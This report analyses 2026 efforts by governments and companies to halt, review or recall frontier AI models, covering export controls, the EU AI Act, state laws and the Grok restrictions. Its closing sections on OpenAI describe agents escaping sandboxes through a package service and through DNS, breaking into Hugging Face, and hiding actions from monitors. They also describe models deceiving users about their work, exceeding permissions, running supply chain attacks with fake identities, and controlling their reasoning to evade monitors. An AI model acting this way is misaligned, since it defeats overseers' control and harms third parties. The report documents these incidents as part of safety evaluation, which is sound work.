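Anthropic was also lucky that OpenAI, its main rival, had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. For part of the shutdown, customers who wanted the most capable model had no obvious alternative. That changed in July. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans and charge for it by usage, but on July 20 it made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the decision to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and, to a lesser extent, the Chinese model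 Kimi 3. Anthropic could have lost many more customers if the shutdown had come a month later.

The Chinese developer Z.ai responded faster, releasing GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, Digital Applied reports. It published the model's weights and argued that advanced AI should not belong only to people whom a government allows to use it. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, William Reinsch, a former US official in charge of export controls, warns that overly strict American controls send buyers to other suppliers and give other countries more reason to develop their own technology. He has seen this happen with night vision equipment, satellites and semiconductors.

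Legion made a similar argument about its own business, claiming in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", according to Business Today (2026). Legion may have overstated its disadvantage, since its competitors had also lost Fable 5 and it fell behind only those that used another company's models. Still, the complaint shows that withdrawing a model puts competitive pressure on customers as well as on the developer.

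The harm to security is the most troubling, and nobody seems to have measured it. According to Hendrix, several allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Each week without it gave attackers more time to find those weaknesses first. The June 26 permission covered only US organizations, so allies had to wait longer, even though the known problem was in the public model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

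An allied government that draws this lesson may buy a less capable model it can control, or spend years building one. Either choice would last longer than the 19-day shutdown. Digital Applied's summary of another CSIS analysis, published while the models were still offline, lists three likely outcomes: a shift to open-weight and rival models, formal rules on exporting AI models, and a negotiated retraction. CSIS correctly thought the retraction was the most likely.

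### Acting fast without a procedure

An official who hears that a powerful model's safeguards have failed can't wait for experts to agree. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a good case that if foreign users might be able to unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious step is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. A suspension that turns out to be wrong can be reversed in a few weeks, but nobody can undo a cyberattack. Reinsch adds that technology companies always believe they can fix a problem, but that experience suggests otherwise.

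Like the FDA in the Bextra case, the government wasn't selling the product. That can produce the opposite bias from a company's, because officials who don't bear the losses from a shutdown may underestimate them. Rozenshtein thinks the administration was exposed to some of those losses, since a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. This may be why both sides wanted a quick settlement.

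The need for speed doesn't explain the secrecy, because Commerce could have sent Anthropic a confidential summary of the weakness with the order and still had the models offline that night. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government offered only verbal evidence. Kessler told the House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to. California's regulators also acted quickly against Cruise, and they published their reasons.

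Members of both parties criticized the process at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the government making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Hoefer warns that each order becomes a precedent, and that over time the precedents can turn into a system of rules that nobody debated.

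Without published standards, outsiders also had no way to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk in February after the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. The later limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were not only trying to punish Anthropic. But OpenAI could limit its model before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw one already in use.

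Two days before the order, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protections against favoritism. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, said Amodei had brought the order on himself with "ridiculous fear mongering". Someone can consistently want a power to exist and object to how it is used, but LeCun has identified an awkward incentive. Anthropic had publicly warned how dangerous its models could be and then received the first order of this kind, so another developer might decide to describe its next model's abilities less frankly. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, makes a related complaint that the government had singled out the company that was both in the lead and widely seen as the most concerned about safety.

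On the public evidence, a complete shutdown lasting almost three weeks was probably excessive. A pause of a few days on Fable 5 alone, with written reasons, would have been much easier to justify. It would have given CAISI time to repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models while letting defenders keep using Mythos 5.

At the hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, as Anthropic had. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the testing process in the president's June executive order. The threat may well persuade some of them to submit their models. But Anthropic says it let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and that didn't prevent the order to take the model offline.

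## Laws and government reviews that can stop or recall a model

The testing process Kessler mentioned comes from an executive order President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order invites developers to let the government test their most powerful models before release, but gives officials no power to block a release. The European Union has a written procedure for recalling a model, but there is no public record of the EU using it. Governments elsewhere have used laws written for other purposes to stop, or try to stop, AI products.

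### The June executive order

An early draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to review each model, while companies wanted 14, according to NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release*. In May the White House was about to announce the order when David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly called him to warn that it would hurt the United States in its race with China. Trump put off the signing, saying he worried about American companies' lead, and the final version cut the review to 30 days, according to KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

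In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put that lead at roughly six months, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A 90-day review would have lasted half as long as that, and a 30-day review lasts a sixth as long. The comparison overstates how much of the lead a review would erase, though, because a developer can keep working on its next model while the government tests the finished one.

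The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets up the review as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
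3. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

In the text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports mostly described the period as ending at the public release.

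The review's tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that flattered its users or helped someone make a pathogen would not qualify on those grounds. The order also contains no procedure for a model that people already use.

A developer that declines to take part can still be given the label. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA applies the label using a test developers can neither see nor contest. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate" and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. An incorrect label would matter little if the program stayed voluntary, but a developer that ignored the label might find it harder to reassure customers and investors.

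The order states that its review section does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Officials have since called this a ban on licensing, but the text does not go that far. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but said the government needs the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the order, which is some evidence that they expected it to burden them little.

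### Who tests the models

The order gave the leading roles to security agencies and the Treasury, although the Commerce Department's CAISI, founded under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, was already the main federal body testing models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed so its testers can measure what a model can do if the safeguards fail, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the work takes place in classified facilities.

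In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days into the job. In May officials made CAISI remove its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. In June a group including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes these events as part of a contest over who evaluates models. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

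OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for the unit to get more money and responsibility. It may have thought CAISI did good work. Analysts also pointed out that security officials might judge more models too risky and delay their release, so developers had a commercial reason to prefer the civilian testers. Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow companies down whichever agency did it.

The pause in publishing lasted well beyond June. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised the issue with the administration. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. By then the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, AP's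 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that it still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British government gives its equivalent.

Some of AP's sources thought closer ties to the president might bring the unit more money, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. Outsiders already lack a published assessment to compare with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's testers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

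The unit still produces guidance, including ten voluntary practices it issued with the NSA and CISA for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behavior, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They would have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff there restarted a test three days after its agents crashed a server.

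### The limits on GPT-5.6

The first major release after the order took place before the review process existed. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

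OpenAI began this restricted release on June 26, although its own rules allowed a wider one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the flagship version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack without help. It therefore stayed below the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI agreed to the limits because it saw them as the best route to a wider launch, but it objected to making them permanent because they kept the model from people who defend computer systems and from ordinary users.

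CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" on July 7, and the public launch followed on July 9. A White House official rejected the source's description, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

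Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems about right. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI could hardly ignore a request from the same administration. An informal request is faster than a formal order and easier to adjust as testing goes on, but the company has no decision to appeal and the public gets no official reasons.

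The delay did fairly little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Fable 5 was also offline for the first five days of the delay, and after Anthropic restored it on July 1, OpenAI was at a disadvantage for only the remaining eight. The same request would have hurt OpenAI much more if Anthropic had been selling an equally capable model to everyone for months.

### Access in July and the unpublished framework

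In mid-July the administration started Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order had called for to help companies and agencies find software flaws and distribute fixes. An unnamed person told CNBC that it would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that this extended to the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The White House again said that everything was voluntary.

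The same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which nearly matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," in a post quoted by ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). He argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Comparable Chinese models weaken the case for limiting American ones, but a delay of a few weeks can still be worthwhile if defenders get Mythos or GPT-5.6 before attackers do.

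After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, the White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but declined to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on sources who attended briefings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a nearly final model makes the results more relevant to the version people will use, but a developer that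 learns of a serious problem 30 days before launch has much less time to fix it than one that learns during training.

The framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Nobody can recall open weights, so a review before release is most useful for the models the framework excludes. Competition seems to be the reason for the exclusion. On the day officials told developers about it, Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice "by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

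Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

### From review to self-policing

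After that the administration moved toward letting companies check themselves. Under the White House accord of September 29, each of the six signatories promised to have internal controls, an internal team to verify them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord fits on one page, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

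CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, and to aim for a board committee review of their compliance by January 31, 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to ask whether a company has met these deadlines. But the accord gives the government no way to intervene if a board committee decides to carry on with a model the auditor considers dangerous.

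The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, may have more influence over a model already in use. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and compel executives to testify. Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

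### The European Union's recall power

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the clearest example of a written power to recall a general-purpose model. The European Commission exercises it through its AI Office. A case would normally go through several steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU.
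2. If the documents aren't enough, or the concern is a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can accept the offer and make it binding.
4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

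A systemic risk is a risk of serious, large-scale harm that comes from how capable or widely used a model is. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to pose one if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a level the leading models passed some time ago.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, and recall includes disabling it for existing ones. For a model that runs on its developer's own computers, a recall would presumably mean cutting off users in the EU. The developer could keep serving the model everywhere else.

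The Act calls the Commission's demand a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion. Under the threshold rule, a fine that large would be enough to change most decisions about whether to comply.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. No decision to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is publicly known from the first four months of these enforcement powers. Four months is a short time, and the Commission can settle a case through dialogue without issuing a formal demand.

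The procedure is probably too slow for an emergency like the one officials thought they faced on June 12. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. Testing comes first and has no fixed deadline. In exchange, the developer learns what the concern is, can offer a cheaper correction and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

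The European Commission faces a different competitive pressure than Washington does. Europe's developers are well behind the leaders, so a recall would mostly take an American or Chinese model away from European businesses while their foreign rivals kept it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly to help companies compete, but it did not propose changing when its powers over general-purpose models begin.

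### California, New York and Florida

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models, as Pillsbury (2026) notes, and a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. Neither the California law nor the New York law lets the state stop a release.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

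A developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework also breaks state law. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. A developer could also use a competitor clause like OpenAI's without breaking the law, because the clause is part of the framework. A $1 million penalty would barely make a developer more willing to withdraw a popular model.

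New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law dropped the ban and follows California's approach much more closely. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

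Something similar had happened in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous one. Developers and investors had argued that it would drive AI work out of the state. In both states, lawmakers approved a power to stop models but could not get it past the governor, while the duties to disclose survived.

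A state can still ask a judge to intervene under its general laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June and has asked for a court order against the company. To grant an order before the case is decided, a Florida court normally has to find that the state is likely to win, that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. The company can contest each point and appeal.

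That procedure suits a model with a documented history of harm better than one that has only shown signs of danger, because a judge needs evidence connecting the product to an injury. It also lets the court order something less drastic than a shutdown, such as a warning or a limit on certain conversations. But a judge has no staff to test the model, and would have to choose between the state's experts and OpenAI's.

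### India's two-week approval rule

India briefly asked for more control over releases than any of these laws give. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory followed a political row over an answer that Google's Gemini gave about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

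Startups and investors objected at once that India would fall behind if companies had to wait for government permission. Within days the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the requirement was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to startups. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

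The original advisory set no standard for approval and no deadline for a decision, so companies had good reason to object even if they supported some review. It was also legally weak, since the ministry issued it as advice and Parliament had never passed a licensing rule for AI. But the concern behind it was reasonable, and a working approval rule would have covered Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India.

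### The restrictions on Grok

Regulators had much more success in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X. Users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in sexual poses or with little clothing, and it was posting the results publicly.

On January 9 X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Critics pointed out that anyone willing to pay could still make the abusive images. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on January 11. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for any user. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The European Commission opened an investigation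 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because its powers over AI models had not yet started. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after the company gave assurances.

xAI never withdrew the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, it first tried a limit on users and then a limit on capabilities. Grok could still answer questions and write code, so a complete withdrawal would have removed a lot of harmless uses to prevent one harmful one. The second correction was a sensible choice that came about two weeks late.

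These regulators could act quickly because the harm was obvious and many countries already had laws against such images. They didn't need to test the model or predict what it might do. Competition was barely a consideration, since no government thought it would fall behind by stopping a chatbot from digitally undressing people. Governments find it much harder to give up a dangerous capability that is also commercially valuable, such as finding software flaws.

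The June action against Anthropic was new in that the government belonged to the developer's home country and its order led to a worldwide shutdown. Other governments had already blocked AI models that customers were using, although Axios reported that the research firm Gartner later called the June action the first such case. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in that country for about a month in 2023, and Indonesia and Malaysia each blocked a model five months before the June action.

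### Comparing the powers

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Evidence needed | Appeal | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review under the June order | Strong hacking ability | Up to 30 days | Classified tests | None in the order | Not covered |
| US export controls | A national security concern | Hours | None made public | Very limited | Yes, worldwide in practice |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act or systemic risk | Probably months | Documents and tests | EU courts | Yes, within the EU |
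| California and New York laws | Broken disclosure or safety duties | After the event | Proof of a violation | State courts | Fines only |
| Court order, as Florida seeks | Probable illegal conduct and harm | Weeks or months | Evidence before a judge | Higher courts | Yes |
| National block, as with Grok | Illegal content | Days | Public examples | Depends on the country | Yes, within the country |

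The export control letter is the fastest power used against a frontier model, and it requires the least explanation. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company has few grounds to challenge one. The EU's procedure is slower, and a model could do a lot of damage while officials and the developer discuss it.

A government could combine the two by allowing a short emergency suspension that expires unless officials publish reasons and test results within, say, ten days. California's DMV already follows roughly this order when it suspends a robotaxi permit. The time limit would also partly address the competitive objection, since a developer can estimate its losses from a ten-day suspension but not from one with no end date.

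## OpenAI's training pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice and cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. No regulator forced it to do so. The pauses and the cancellation are easy to confuse, but GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause.

| Decision | Models affected | Reason | What happened next |
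|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, announced August 18 | New models meant for release, including some training of Astra | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Training resumed in stages, and GPT-6 Astra launched on September 3 |
| Pause from September 20 to October 1 | The most capable models in training | One model got around its internet restrictions | Training resumed, except for that model |
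| Cancellation on September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra | It misled users about its work and exceeded its permissions | Users stayed on GPT-6 Astra |

### The Hugging Face break-in and the August pause

The break-in resulted from a cybersecurity test named ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents working on those tasks rarely gave up. They left each other messages in a service meant only to supply software packages, reached the internet through it, and searched other companies' systems for answers. Most of them already had the code but believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check that, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

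In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a server outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. OpenAI also had monitoring software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests.

When OpenAI later replayed the incident with its newer monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably makes the monitors look more effective than they are, since OpenAI had improved them after studying the same incident.

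OpenAI responded by stopping research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI disclosed these measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause seems to have ended by then, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

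The break-in was only one of the reasons. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

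According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest training run restarted on August 28. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause delayed later models more than the one about to launch. Two days after publishing that account, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and released GPT-6 Astra, limiting the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### The September escape

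On September 20, an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues about a blog post. OpenAI had limited it to a stored copy of the web, and its searches kept failing. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's account of what happened next. The agent discovered that DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot told it that Paris is the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, including four that asked for ways to get wider internet access.

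The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. If this alert fell under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for likely critical breaches, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows.

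OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. It still decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, because this was the first escape since it had strengthened its defenses. The company's safety case for the run relied on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The monitoring worked, but the first assumption was false.

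OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. Its training already penalized this kind of behavior, but the agent did it anyway.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, along with badly configured services, that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. The pause seems well justified, because closing only the DNS gap and restarting the next day would have left other ways out.

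In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

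Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the escape. It decided on the wider pause only afterward, so some of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Mint, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. It was also more persistent, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

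GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra's better and worse behavior may be related. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when the work gets difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from the earlier model. In a simulated task, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. The model found a secret access key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A lazier model would have reported that it was stuck. Training that rewards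 a model for getting past obstacles can also teach it to get past restrictions that keep it from finishing a task.

It isn't publicly known who made the final decision. The Journal reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the outcome to the press. Under OpenAI's written rules, Sam Altman or someone he designated would make the decision. In its public explanations, OpenAI didn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended cancelling the launch, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee took part.

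Jain's public explanation contained no test scores. CBS News quoted the statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fairly narrow failure, but outsiders don't know what the bar was. The word "cancelled" is open to dispute. NPR called the decision a delay, which is fair in the sense that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further.

### The risks of staying on GPT-6 Astra

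OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, so there was nothing to roll back. Users stayed on GPT-6 Astra, which also had problems. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on how often GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks nobody asked for.

OpenAI's own tests had been encouraging. In one based on the Hugging Face incident, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target nearby that they were not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' work. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

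In a different test, AISI examined whether the model would try a supply chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. It gave the model cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach a real system.

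GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its attempts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

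Clearer instructions greatly reduced the misbehavior. In the results AISI gave OpenAI for the system card, the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI's later report gives a much higher rate than the 12%, 29.2%, probably because the two figures come from different versions of the test. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

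These rates don't predict how often the public model would attack anyone. AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block this behavior, and the model often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. The results would be much less worrying if the model attacked only when it correctly believed nothing was real, but Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, said it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

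AISI's results and OpenAI's can both be right, because a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning a general rule about permission. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested how well each model could follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control over its reasoning could more easily hide its intentions from software that reads it.

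OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at the thing AISI was worried about, so the older model was probably safer, and none of this means that OpenAI should have launched the newer one. But a company that mainly checks whether a new model is worse than the last one can keep a serious flaw for several generations.

OpenAI had no clearly safer model to return to if it had also wanted to roll back GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked less often in AISI's test but did worse in many of OpenAI's tests. In one, it followed improper instructions from a simulated message board 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

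### What the decisions cost

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched models and services for programmers. It competes with Anthropic for those customers. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Such promises are weak evidence that many people left.

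Anthropic was in a good position to take them. In thezvi's judgment, its Opus 5.5 had a clear edge among the most capable models. By contrast, Anthropic's best public model was offline for part of the GPT-5.6 delay.

Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI had cancelled the launch almost exactly when that two-month period began. This is consistent with holding back the model having hurt sales, but the figure covers the whole company, and growth could have slowed for many other reasons. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

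Under the threshold rule, C was still fairly low for such a prominent model, because no customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model already in use was strong, and OpenAI kept the base model. A rollback a month after launch would have been much more disruptive.

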